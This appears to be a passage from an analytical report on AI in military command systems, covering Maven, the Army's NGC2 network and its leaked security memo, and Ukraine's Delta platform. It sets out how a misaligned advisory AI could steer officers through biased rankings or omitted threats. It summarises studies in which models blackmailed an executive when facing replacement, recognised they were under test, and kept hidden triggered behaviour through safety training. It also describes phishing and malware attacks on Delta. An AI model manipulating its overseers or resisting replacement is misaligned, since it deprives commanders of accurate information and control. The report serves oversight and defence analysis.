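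The Air Force has continued the series. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends from a larger experiment in May 2026 again pointed to faster decisions, but analysis was still under way. Another two-week DASH took place in July 2026, according to Henley in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. The Air Force built an "orchestrator" for it, a government-owned interface that competing companies can plug their tools into. The article describes the design but gives no figures for speed or for the share of workable plans.

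### How an adviser could direct a force

In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 options per problem. No commander will read 300 options, so a program has to rank them. The faster the tools generate plans, the more the commander's choice depends on that ranking.

Suppose a misaligned AI inside a system like Maven tries to leave an air base undefended. It has no authority to give orders to the base's missile battery, but it could list that battery first whenever a distant drone needs shooting down, until the battery runs out of missiles. It could also rate a better-placed battery as unavailable, or leave a real threat to the base off the map. Every officer involved would make a reasonable choice from the options on the screen, but the AI would be directing the battery by controlling what the officers saw.

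Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that decision support software shapes a decision before any person takes part in it. The software can fail without hostile intent. An AI rewarded for confirmed targets may learn to favour targets that are easy to confirm over those that matter, and one that learns to please its users may understate the number of civilians near a target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect officers to trust such output too readily (automation bias), especially when time is short and the software combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation. They note that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover software that only advises.

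The time available to review each recommendation varies. The head of the agency that formerly oversaw Maven said the system can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If 20 people shared them, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation. The war in Iran involved 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 14 an hour, so the same 20 people, working around the clock, could have spent more than 80 minutes on each. On the first day, with 1,000 targets, they would have had almost half an hour for each. This arithmetic is crude, since staff also have to consider the targets they reject, and they have less than half an hour to approve a strike on a moving launcher. But it suggests that a force can control how rushed its approvals are by deciding how many people to assign to the work and how many recommendations to request.

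The published results of the DASH experiments cover the speed, number and quality of plans, but not how often crews noticed a bad one, so they do not establish how well people check the plans. A participant in DASH-3 told the Air Force that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that working with them increased her trust. Warranted trust is desirable, but it is hard for observers to distinguish from automation bias until the tool fails.

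Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that the AI only makes recommendations, and that orders to fire still pass through officers. An AI that wanted to move a large part of the force would have to persuade many people in separate chains of command, any of whom might telephone a unit and find that the map is wrong. Some users also distrust AI. The War Zone notes that in a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a pilot switched off his AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him.

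This reply is strong against the worst case. An AI will not persuade an ordinary battery commander to fire on his own capital by ranking that option first, because the proposal itself would give the AI away. The reply is much weaker against advice that looks routine, such as striking the wrong enemy vehicle, wasting scarce missiles or waiting another hour. Separate chains of command help less when everyone in them looks at the same map. An AI that only advises could therefore influence a very large part of a force, but only towards actions its officers already consider plausible. That could be enough for an attacker who only needs most of the force to hesitate, as in Forethought's coup scenario.

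Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement and to have people review every AI-generated target at each stage. This would reduce the speed that makes the software attractive. The reviews would work better if reviewers had a source of information other than the software they are checking.

### The plan for AI agents

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 points towards more delegation to AI. Its seven "pace-setting projects" include Swarm Forge, which looks for new ways of fighting with and against AI; Ender's Foundry, which speeds up AI-based simulation; and Agent Network, which covers battle management. An AI agent is software that carries out tasks on its own initiative instead of waiting for a user's question. The Pentagon's digital and AI office leads Agent Network, with partners including the commands for the Pacific and for Latin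 America, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*.

The project's scope includes "kill chain execution", which could mean that agents send orders or only that they help staff through the last steps. The Department of War classifies the project as battle management and decision support, which suggests the second reading. According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force, which uses agents in its own planning model, has said that it wants an AI staff officer that drafts plans, not an AI commander that orders the use of lethal force. Agents that only draft plans can still have a good deal of influence, as the example of the battery shows.

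The same strategy accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) quotes this line and notes that the strategy does not define alignment. The position is defensible, because if a rival's headquarters plans ten times faster, caution also gets people killed, and every weapon ever fielded was imperfect. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how imperfectly aligned systems fail.

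CNAS argues that AI systems fail differently from ordinary unreliable machines. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers could trace a fault of that kind in the code and correct it. They cannot read a neural network's aims from its code, because the network learns its behaviour from data. If a network has learned to pick the wrong targets, making it more capable makes it better at finding them. It may also pass every test, because the wrong aim and the right one lead to the same behaviour until conditions change. In one experiment an AI learned to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI still ran to the right.

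The evidence on the most capable models is more recent and more disputed. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, placed leading models in a simulated firm where they could read and send email. Models facing replacement often blackmailed an executive. CNAS concedes that critics had reason to call the set-up unrealistic, and that misbehaviour in actual use had been milder. In some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, showed awareness more than 80% of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. Anthropic also trained models to act normally until a trigger appeared, and the hidden behaviour survived later safety training.

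These tests used general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier, mostly in fictional office settings. None took place in a military system, and CNAS notes that little research has examined whether military settings change the behaviour. The findings are still relevant to Maven, which reportedly uses a version of Claude. They weaken the assurance that a model which behaved well in testing will behave well in war, when the enemy tries to create situations nobody tested.

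CNAS's argument about permissions is the part that matters most for protective fragmentation. Organisations currently deny AI planning tools the authority to carry out decisions. CNAS expects growing pressure to relax these limits as the tools improve, because a good planner is more useful when connected to command systems. An advisory tool would then become a node with tasking authority through a series of small steps that each look sensible. CNAS wants agencies to run exercises in which a red team (staff who play the attacker) receives the access a misaligned model would have and tries to do harm without triggering the safeguards. It also suggests buying from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model can check another's. The Air Force's orchestrator would make that easier, but all the competing advice would then pass through one interface.

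## The Army's Next Generation Command and Control and its 2025 security memo

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's main contribution to CJADC2, replaces older single-function systems, such as those for artillery fire, logistics or airspace management, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Maven connects headquarters across many commands, while NGC2 extends down to the tablets that Army soldiers carry. In September 2025 the official responsible for authorising the prototype warned in a memo that it lacked basic security controls. The memo leaked, so outsiders can compare in some detail the joined system with the separate ones it replaces.

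### The four layers

GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes NGC2 as a stack of four layers. The Army requested the amounts below for each layer in fiscal year 2026.

- **Transport** ($1,742 million) moves data between users by radio, satellite and other links.
- **Infrastructure** ($1,211 million) provides storage and computing power, both in the cloud and on machines that work without it.
- **Data** ($140 million) gives every application the same source of information.
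- **Application** ($215 million) consists of the programs and maps that soldiers use.

The data layer, which does the most to end the old separation between systems, receives about 4% of the $3.3 billion total, while transport and infrastructure receive almost nine-tenths. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's purchases of command systems, said it is easier to provide data and applications at higher headquarters than to provide radios and small computers to units in the field (DefenseScoop, *‘Ready, but not done’*, 2026). The Army may therefore connect a corps headquarters' data well before it has the hardware to keep that headquarters in touch with its troops.

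Three companies supply most of the data layer. Lattice, from the drone and software maker Anduril, and Foundry, from Palantir, move data between field computers and the cloud. Raft's software translates formats and keeps a register of the available data and services, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Anduril says the design brings together data from secure and unclassified networks, according to Taylor's *Next Generation Command and Control prototype to be developed for U.S. Army* (2025). If so, this software also has to enforce some of the classification barriers that used to come from keeping networks separate.

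### One fire mission

Suppose a scout sees an enemy rocket launcher behind a ridge. With separate systems, his report goes into the artillery's software. Before a howitzer can fire, an artillery officer has to ask the airspace staff whether any helicopter or drone will cross the path of the shells, and the supply staff which battery has the right ammunition. Each staff keeps that information in its own system, so the officer has to ask by radio or chat, wait, and enter the answers by hand.

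With a shared layer, the scout marks the launcher on his tablet. The artillery application can read its position, the tracks of nearby aircraft and each battery's stock of shells straight away, because the other applications have already published them. It proposes a battery and a safe time to fire, an officer approves, and the gun crew receives the mission on a screen. In this simplified example, the process is faster because staff no longer have to ask each other for the information.

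It is hard to establish how much time this saves. Anduril published the best-known result after a live-fire exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, in September 2025, in which soldiers fired 26 missions with M777 howitzers alongside crews using the older system. The company wrote that one team struggled with delays while the other was "firing digitally in seconds", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*. The passage gives no exact time for either crew, and Anduril was describing its own product. The U.S. Army also gives no figures for its claim that NGC2 has shortened the digital kill chain and lets soldiers deal with more targets in less time.

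### The exercises of 2026

The Army's Test and Evaluation Command, which is separate from the office that buys NGC2, evaluated the Ivy Sting exercise in January and February 2026. According to GAO's summary of its report, the testers found that the Army had exchanged data with other services and allies, that the AI applications had improved, and that the transport layer was resilient and effective, though the exercise had not fully stressed it. They left it to later events to examine how the data layer and the cloud work together when links are poor.

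In May the 4th Infantry Division ran NGC2 under simulated cyber and electromagnetic attack across two training areas in Colorado, with more than 160 field computers, 2,500 devices and 40 applications (Military Times, *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system*, 2026). In July the division took it to the Mojave Desert for Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day exercise with about 10,000 soldiers and a resident opposing force.

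DefenseScoop spent four days there and spoke to dozens of soldiers. Troops liked the live tracking of friendly positions and some of the AI applications. NGC2 is also meant to make command posts harder to find by letting them shrink and give off fewer signals. But computers and antennas overheated, and soldiers cooled the antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Connections also dropped fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data that soldiers needed. Some troops kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Schneider considers this kind of fallback important, though for a different reason.

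The network also reached fewer weapons than its description suggests. No soldier interviewed in DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (2026) said the drones they tested were on the network, though Anduril said its Bolt-M drone was. An intruder in the system in July might have seen the positions of a whole division, but would probably have found few machines to command directly.

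*Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that more than 100 assessors recorded results in the desert. Their data would be better evidence than the interviews, but the Army's public announcements about the exercise contain no measured times. Lieutenant Colonel Charles Timm, who led the simulations, hoped to model non-kinetic effects, such as jamming and cyberattack, more fully by the next experiment. The July exercise may therefore have tested NGC2's resistance to cyberattack less severely than its resistance to heat.

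### What the memo found

Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed the memo on 5 September 2025. Breaking Defense obtained it, and Reuters saw it. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, adding that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes his complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight.

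The first flaw was that any authorised user could reach all applications and data, regardless of clearance or job. An intruder who stole a supply clerk's account could presumably have read the division's positions, target lists and plans. An AI agent with an ordinary account could have done the same much faster, and combined the information to work out where the division meant to attack. On the older systems, a clerk's account would normally have opened little beyond the logistics software, because the artillery's data was kept elsewhere.

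The memo also said that the system did not log what users did. Investigators could not have established what a hostile account had read or changed, and a careful intruder could have stayed in the system for months. Logs matter even more with a misaligned AI than with a hacker, because a record of its behaviour may be the only way to detect it. It is unclear whether the older systems kept better logs, but they required an intruder moving from logistics to artillery to get past a second login or a human operator, and either might have exposed the intrusion.

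The Army had also let third-party applications onto the platform without assessing their security itself. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three more each had over 200 flaws that still needed assessment, though such lists usually include many that nobody could exploit. But a single serious flaw might have let an attacker get from a minor program to data that every other program relied on. The attacker could, for example, have removed a helicopter from the airspace picture, and an officer would then have approved a fire mission through its path. On a separate logistics system, a flawed program could have corrupted the logistics data, but the error would have spread further only if a person passed it on.

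Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary could gain "persistent undetectable access". His findings on access are strong evidence for seeing, one of the four powers that a node may have over a unit. Advising and disabling are plausible, because an attacker who can alter shared data can mislead its users or make it useless to them. The published extracts do not establish that an account could have given a gun crew an unauthorized order, and they do not report an actual break-in. The system covered only part of one division at the time, so it was a poor route to control of the Army.

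### The replies

Anduril told Reuters that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had switched on existing Lattice features that the first prototype did not use. He also accused whoever leaked the memo of bad faith, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025).

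If Luckey is right, the flaws were easy to repair, but soldiers were using a shared system with its protections turned off. Incompatibility kept older systems separate, and an operator could not turn it off by accident. Access controls on a joined network can be much more precise, but someone has to configure them and keep them configured through every update.

Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". This is compatible with the memo, because the memo's published counts of code flaws are for third-party applications. The complaints about access and logging apply to NGC2 as a whole, and Palantir did not address them in that statement.

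Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and reduce them. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) reports that he said on 3 October, four weeks after the memo, that many of the problems had taken only days or weeks to fix. He thought one application still had some vulnerabilities, and he expected the Army to decide soon whether to grant Palantir's cloud service a standing approval, which would allow faster software updates.

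The case for treating the memo as a normal step is fairly good. The Army had ordered an 11-month prototype in July, and an official who authorises software is supposed to list its faults before more people depend on it. A fault found in September 2025 is easier to correct than one found after ten divisions have the system. But the missing controls were basic, and the howitzers at Fort Carson fired on 16 September, eleven days after Chiulli signed the memo. The Army has not published which gaps it had closed by then.

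Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the memo itself and said that officials should raise such concerns in conversation. Conversation might well get faults repaired sooner, but it leaves no document for an auditor or a later commander to check.

### What outsiders have confirmed

Two news organisations have verified that the memo exists, and the Army accepts that the early prototype had the weaknesses it describes. The evidence that those weaknesses have been fixed comes from the Army and its contractors. No outside body appears to have published a test of the fixes.

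GAO's audit, which ran from January 2025 to August 2026, examined whether the Army responds to users and can afford to expand the system. The report has no findings or recommendations on cybersecurity and does not mention the memo. It says only that the Army's testers planned to review system vulnerabilities at later events, so it supports neither Chiulli's warning nor the Army's reassurance.

Army officers gave Axios a more specific account during the July exercise. They said every application now undergoes code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it, and security teams keep scanning it afterwards. Army Cyber Command has also assessed the system's defences over the past year. In recent testing, monitoring tools detected odd behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while staff investigated whether somebody had compromised it. If this is accurate,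 the Army can now see at least some of what happens on the platform, which Chiulli said it could not do. However, an attacker who learned how to trigger automatic isolation could deprive a unit of a program it needs during a battle.

The login shows the conflict between security and ease of use. An earlier version of the tablet software made troops type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves, inside moving vehicles. Commanders had it changed so that soldiers log in once, with further checks in the background. Few people would defend the old login, but the security of a tablet captured after login now depends on those background checks. Zero trust, the Pentagon's general remedy for weak internal barriers, is meant to supply such checks.

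### One data layer for the whole Army

Until June 2026 the Army had two versions of NGC2, one led by Anduril at the 4th Infantry Division and the other by Lockheed Martin at the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. Officials told GAO that using several suppliers encouraged innovation and let them revisit their choices. Having two versions also meant that a flaw in one company's data layer would not necessarily affect both divisions.

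On 22 June the Army put Anduril in charge of a common data layer for both divisions. Lockheed still adapts applications and hardware for the 25th, but it now helps install Anduril's layer there, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026). The decision makes sense because two incompatible data layers would have recreated the problem NGC2 was supposed to solve. A serious flaw in Lattice could now affect every division that receives it, though the Army would have only one product to repair.

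Anduril itself argues against letting one firm run every part of the Army's command system, in a statement quoted in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026). The application layer remains open. More than 60 companies already contribute to NGC2, and in October the Army gave nine companies contracts worth $93.6 million to build applications, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026). Each new program adds to the attack surface, the points where an intruder could enter or influence the system. Having many suppliers keeps the Army from depending on one firm's applications, but it can also let in more flaws, as the memo's third finding shows.

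Better access control may not be enough if the Army adds AI as planned, because the AI's job could require the broad access that Chiulli criticised in ordinary accounts. Striveworks, a software company, is building the basic AI layer for use at corps level and says its models will compress "hours of staff work into seconds", according to Breaking Defense's *Striveworks to build AI layer for NGC2 at corps level, Army says* (2026). To do a staff's work, an AI has to read artillery, supply and airspace data together. The Army could still give it separate, narrower permissions for each task, or let it read widely without letting it write or send orders.

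The Army has begun expanding NGC2. III Armored Corps in Texas started to receive the basic layers in September 2026, and I Corps is next. I Corps' commander, Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, said in October that equipping it by the end of fiscal year 2027 would depend on resources outside his control (Ceder, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, 2026). Anduril's Zach Kramer said there was no "locked plan" for the divisions after that (Defense Daily, *NGC2 Architecture To Be Deployed Across Army’s I Corps*, 2026).

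GAO made the same criticism in August. The Army has no schedule showing which units it will equip each year from 2027 to 2032, when it tentatively aims to have equipped 11 divisions and four corps. It also has no estimate of the total cost. The Army estimates that the full stack for the 4th Infantry Division cost over $1 billion. In February, officials based their yearly cost figures on equipping two units a year. At that pace, the Army would equip 12 more units in fiscal years 2027 through 2032, bringing the total, including the 4th Infantry Division, to 13 of the 15 it wants. Some divisions will probably keep their older, separate systems into the 2030s because the Army has not yet found the money to replace them.

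## Delta: how Ukraine joined its battlefield systems during the war

Ukraine's main battle management system, Delta, started as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. Delta has faced real attackers since at least August 2022, while the US Army tested NGC2 against simulated ones in the desert. Delta therefore provides better evidence of what happens when an enemy tries to enter a joined network than the American programmes do. Much of that evidence comes from the Ukrainian government, which has good reasons to keep any failures secret.

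### From a volunteer map to the whole force

The volunteers belonged to Aerorozvidka, a group that began using drones for reconnaissance around the time of Ukraine's 2014 revolution. In 2016 some of them joined the armed forces and built the first version of Delta in unit A2724, according to Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces*. The unit later became the defence ministry's innovation centre, which runs Delta today. The government formally approved the system on 4 February 2023, about a year into the full-scale war, and allowed the ministry to host it in a cloud outside Ukraine, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine to introduce Delta situational awareness system for military* (2023).

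In August 2024 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced that every unit in the defence and security sector would use Delta, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Delta situation awareness system now operational across all defense units* (2024). The ministry's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels* reports that a later defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, signed another order to deploy it at all levels. The second order suggests that units had not fully adopted Delta after the first announcement. Even after that order, the defence publisher Janes thought it unclear whether Delta would become the forces' main command system.

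In CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, Kateryna Bondar describes how developers added programs to the map one at a time. Nearly three years into the full-scale war, these included:

- Delta Monitor, the map itself, to which soldiers were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects a month;
- Mission Control, a timetable in which drone crews planned about 106,000 missions a month, so that they would not jam each other or duplicate work;
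- UA DroneID, which identifies drones as friendly or hostile;
- Vezha, which shows live drone video and began as the work of a Territorial Defence battalion;
- Avengers, an AI platform that searches video for enemy equipment;
- a secure chat service, and a store of approved apps for soldiers' phones.

The developers were then aiming for 100,000 users. Scroll.media later reported more than 150,000 simultaneous views of drone video, but one operator may watch many streams, so the number of people watching could be much smaller.

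### From a drone's camera to a strike

James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American mission that assists Ukraine's forces, describes how a sighting reaches the Delta map in the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a vehicle at the edge of a wood. Avengers flags the vehicle, and a person checks the video, classifies the object as specifically as the picture allows, perhaps as "howitzer" or "unknown", and publishes the sighting to a layer of the map. The record holds the position, the time, an image and the name or handle of whoever reported it.

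Every user with permission sees the same record at once. An electronic warfare team can add a radio signal it has picked up from the vehicle, while another drone crew keeps watching. A strike crew can message the crew that found the vehicle to ask whether it is still there.

The commander responsible for the area decides whether to strike. Ukraine gives much of this authority to the lowest level able to act, so he doesn't need to ask a distant headquarters, though his superiors can see the target and redirect the effort. Andreasen contrasts this with the American process, in which the report goes up through several staffs and the order comes back down. Ukraine's speed depends on this delegation as well as on the shared record that Delta provides.

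The ministry says that Avengers finds 70% of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, and takes about 2.2 seconds to detect each one. The 70% figure does not measure how often it flags something harmless. Some strike drones can stay locked on to a target for the last seconds of flight after a person has chosen it. Andreasen found that experienced pilots often prefer to fly those seconds themselves because they hit more often that way. He also says machines that search for, select and attack targets without a person remain uncommon.

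### Why it went faster, and what Ukraine gave up

Urgent need is the simplest explanation for Delta's rapid development. Its developers issued more than 30 releases with over 40 new features in 2022, while soldiers were using it in combat. They also had an easier starting point than the Pentagon, because Ukraine probably had fewer digital systems to preserve. They could get one map working before connecting anything else to it.

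Soldiers could open Delta's map on devices they already had, since Delta runs in a browser or as a phone app. Cloud hosting let developers update Delta centrally, and servers abroad were out of reach of Russian missiles.

These choices all had drawbacks. A cloud system needs a connection, which Ukraine's troops get largely from Starlink satellites. Many soldiers use personal or donated phones, which are harder to secure than army-issued equipment. The app store can put military software in an encrypted area of the phone and wipe it remotely, but Bondar reports that its use was voluntary. Another CSIS study, *How and Why Ukraine's Military Is Going Digital*, asks whether Ukraine can sustain such rapid, bottom-up progress without learning to standardise and scale it.

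Ukraine's largest concession was probably giving up physical separation. Andreasen complains that American target data often sits on a secret network that drone crews have no terminal to access. Ukraine put the data where crews can reach it and relies on accounts and permissions to keep others out. This saves time in every engagement, but it makes a stolen login much more useful to an attacker, who can use it from any browser instead of also needing a terminal inside a guarded headquarters.

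### How good the evidence of benefit is

Ukrainian officials have made large claims for Delta. Rustem Umerov, defence minister in 2024, credited it with destroying more than $15 billion of Russian equipment. The ministry later said that Delta supports the targeting of more than 2,000 enemy assets a day, and that over half a million verified targets a year are damaged or neutralised. But Kohanets's *AI-Powered Battle Network* cites Shmyhal for a total of just over 130,000 verified targets since Delta's launch. At the ministry's daily rate, reaching that total would take about 65 days. UA.News' *Ukraine will grant Germany access to the DELTA digital combat system* reports that soldiers entered more than 200,000 drone strikes into the system in June 2026 alone.

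Some of the gap may come from counting different things, such as strikes, targets and confirmed losses. As with Maven, none of the figures measures how many strikes would have happened without Delta.

Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, said that passing on a target for a strike might once have taken as much as 72 hours and now takes minutes, according to Briefly's *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking*, which summarises Business Insider. He was comparing an old worst case with a typical case today, and drones also became far more numerous over those years. A large improvement is still plausible, given how many handoffs the shared record removes.

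The best-known outside test of Delta is Hedgehog 2025, an exercise in Estonia with more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries. CEPA's *The Heart of War*, relying partly on a Wall Street Journal report, says that ten Ukrainian drone specialists joined Estonian units and brought Delta with them. In a day of mock combat, the drone forces eliminated two battalions and left their parent units unable to fight. A former Estonian drone specialist who took part called the results "horrible" for the opposing British and Estonian troops.

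The ten Ukrainians who are sometimes said to have beaten two battalions on their own were working inside Estonian units. CEPA's account leaves out how the umpires decided that a drone had destroyed a vehicle, whether the losing side could jam drones or shoot them down, and how many drones that side had. Without these details, it is hard to judge how difficult the test was. If the umpires counted every drone that reached a vehicle as a kill, they would have recorded far more losses than a real battle would produce.

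Andreasen reports a similar result from a training centre in Germany, where a platoon-sized Ukrainian unit stopped an American armoured brigade. He wants the US Army to buy Delta, and he gives no rules or figures for the exercise either. Both cases are good evidence that conventional units unused to being watched from the air fare badly against experienced drone crews. But the effect of the software can't be separated from that of the drones, the crews' experience and their authority to strike without asking permission. That would require the same crews to fight with and without Delta, and no independent study appears to have made this comparison.

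Units that have to produce results every day have used Delta in combat for more than four years, under jamming and cyberattack. Soldiers tend to drop software that wastes their time, so Delta is very likely useful, but its long use does not show how useful it is.

### The attacks on Delta

A developer told The Record that in August 2022 Russian hackers set up a fake Delta login page and obtained the data one user entered there (*Military operations software in Ukraine was hit by Russian hackers*). On 1 November a pro-Russian group called Joker DPR claimed that it had penetrated Delta and could watch Ukrainian forces use it. The defence ministry replied the same day that the data was secure and that it had detected "no unauthorised breaches" (Petrenko, 2022, *Defence Ministry reports new Russian psyop against Ukraine's Armed Forces*). Two days later the group repeated its claim on the Instagram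 page of Ukraine's commander-in-chief, which it had hijacked.

The Record found that the hackers had gained limited access. Its parent company, the security firm Recorded Future, reached a similar view in *Joker DPR and the Information War* (2023). The firm's strongest argument is that the images the group published could mostly have come from individual user accounts, which the group might have entered with stolen passwords or help from insiders. The firm also argues that the ministry would not have formally adopted a badly compromised system three months later, but the ministry could have repaired the system first or failed to notice the damage. The official denial and the finding of limited access could both be true, because a login with a soldier's real password may not look like a breach.

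Delta gives users at different levels of command different permissions, so one stolen account should not reveal everything. Chiulli found that the first NGC2 prototype lacked this control.

The best-documented attack came in December 2022. Hackers had taken over a defence ministry employee's email account and used it, along with messaging apps, to tell Delta users to update their security certificates. *UAC-0142 APT targets Ukraine’s Delta military intelligence program* (Paganini, 2022) describes the attack, drawing on an alert by CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team. An attached PDF imitated a police intelligence digest and linked to a file on a fake Delta site. When a user opened the file, it imitated a certificate installation while installing two malicious programs. FateGrab copied documents, emails and databases from the computer, and StealDeal took data from the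 web browser, which many users use to open Delta.

Public sources do not establish how many users opened the file or what they lost. The ministry's innovation centre told CERT-UA about the attack on 17 December, two days after the hackers prepared the program, and CERT-UA published a warning the next day. A spokesperson for the centre said it responds immediately when a user is compromised, and that it had stopped the attack "in the preparation stage". The Record first wrote that the hackers had breached Delta, then corrected this to say they had only targeted it. Quick reporting of the attack seems to have contained it, probably with help from software that looks for suspicious user behaviour.

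The ministry does not appear to have announced new access rules afterwards. According to Andreasen, users now log in with a hardware key, a second check on their phone or another approved method. Andreasen also says administrators can revoke access or wipe a device. It is unclear which of these measures the phishing prompted. A second check makes a stolen password much less useful, but it does little to stop someone who picks up a tablet while a soldier is still logged in.

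In 2023 the SBU, Ukraine's security service, said that Sandworm, a Russian intelligence hacking group, had used tablets captured on the battlefield to try to enter the forces' "combat data exchange system" and spread malicious software. The SBU found nearly ten malicious programs, all designed to extract information, and said it had blocked the attempt. It did not name Delta, so the target may have been another system.

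More recently, an international company that the ministry did not name spent two months assessing Delta, Vezha and Avengers against more than 160 security requirements. It found no deviations, according to the ministry's statement in Censor.NET's *DELTA combat system successfully passes independent cybersecurity assessment*. The result is reassuring about the systems' design, but it is weak evidence that tired soldiers will recognise a convincing phishing email.

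### What Delta can show and what it can order

All the known attacks on Delta were attempts to obtain information. Russian artillery could use a map of Ukrainian positions to choose where to fire. An intruder with permission to publish could also add false targets, such as a howitzer where a Ukrainian platoon is hiding, though no public report describes this happening. The crew of a strike drone would probably see the mistake through its camera, but a gun crew firing at coordinates might not. Delta never deletes data and attaches a name or handle to each record, so investigators could at least trace the false report to an account.

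A hostile AI in the place of Avengers would do more harm by not flagging targets. For example, it could leave out an enemy column that appears in video nobody is watching. Crews would still find some of the vehicles by watching their own video or by using detection software that runs on the drone or its control station and doesn't depend on Delta.

Delta's power to give orders is much smaller, but it is growing. A new module, Order Desk, lets soldiers request supplies, forward the request for delivery and track it. In the first month and a half of its pilot, it handled more than 10,000 supply orders totalling almost 500 tonnes, according to UA.News' *W systemie bojowym DELTA uruchomiono funkcję śledzenia dostaw sprzętu na pozycje*. It may later cover other operational tasks. Bondar also describes work on software to coordinate every step from reconnaissance to the confirmed destruction of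 a target. At an exercise in Portugal in September 2024, the Ukrainian navy used Delta to coordinate more than fifty uncrewed craft, but it is unclear whether Delta sent the craft instructions or only helped their operators work together.

So far, somebody who seized Delta could see and mislead a large part of Ukraine's forces but could directly control few weapons. Switching it off could also do damage, since drone crews would lose their flight timetable and their means of recognising friendly drones. Recorded Future adds that commanders who merely doubt Delta may hesitate to use it, which would explain why Joker DPR exaggerated its own success.

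The app store is part of the management plane, which is used to configure, update and command a network's devices. An attacker who controlled the store might be able to send a malicious update to thousands of phones, or wipe them all during an assault. Use of the store is voluntary, which leaves some phones badly protected but also keeps them out of reach of such an attack.

### Kropyva and the separation that remains

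Many Ukrainian units also use Kropyva, a map and command program that first became popular with the artillery. Bondar cites a ministry survey in which Kropyva and Delta were both among the forces' three most-used combat systems. The two exchange data but are not fully integrated. Recorded Future expected the forces to switch to a system such as Kropyva if they found a serious intrusion in Delta. Lyuba Shipovich of the technology charity Dignitas Ukraine told CEPA that both systems can work offline. A gun crew that loses its connection therefore still has a map, but the map stops updating.

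This makes Kropyva a fallback of the kind Schneider recommends, and a better one than an old system that nobody has practised with. It is weaker as a barrier, because a soldier may well keep both programs on the same phone, where malicious software that controls the phone could watch both. False targets could also pass from one program to the other through the data they share. Google found a Russian group imitating Kropyva to break into soldiers' accounts on the messaging app Signal, according to The Record's *Russian state hackers spy on Ukrainian military through Signal app*.

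The way units operate probably does more than Kropyva to limit what one intruder could command. Local commanders decide on strikes, the owners of a video stream choose who may watch it, and some drones never connect to Delta. To turn a brigade's drones against its own side, an intruder would have to deceive or replace many crews, each with its own controls. Much of this protection comes from people doing the work, so it will shrink if Ukraine automates more of it.

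### A German copy

Delta was designed to exchange data with allies' equipment, and by 2023 it had been shown to work with 15 command systems from ten countries. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Battlefield Innovation* (2024) describes tests the following year in which Delta met five interoperability standards. It also sent the positions of friendly forces to Topaz, the Polish fire-control software for howitzers that Ukraine already uses. The published descriptions of that link mention data but no orders to fire.

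In November 2026 Ukraine agreed to let Germany use Delta. Under a letter of intent, Germany can adapt the system and help develop it, without access to Ukrainian combat data (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA*, 2026). The two countries still need a separate agreement on the technical and legal terms (Defence24, *Germany to be first to deploy Ukrainian combat system*, 2026). Other countries are waiting, and Delta's technology chief said the first of them should receive the system in 2027 (Allison, *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine’s Delta battle system*, 2026).

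If the German version runs on its own servers with its own accounts, a password stolen from a German user will not work on the Ukrainian version. The two versions would still share code, including any flaws in it, but German engineers would also be looking for those flaws.

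## NATO's federated mission networks and shared access among allies

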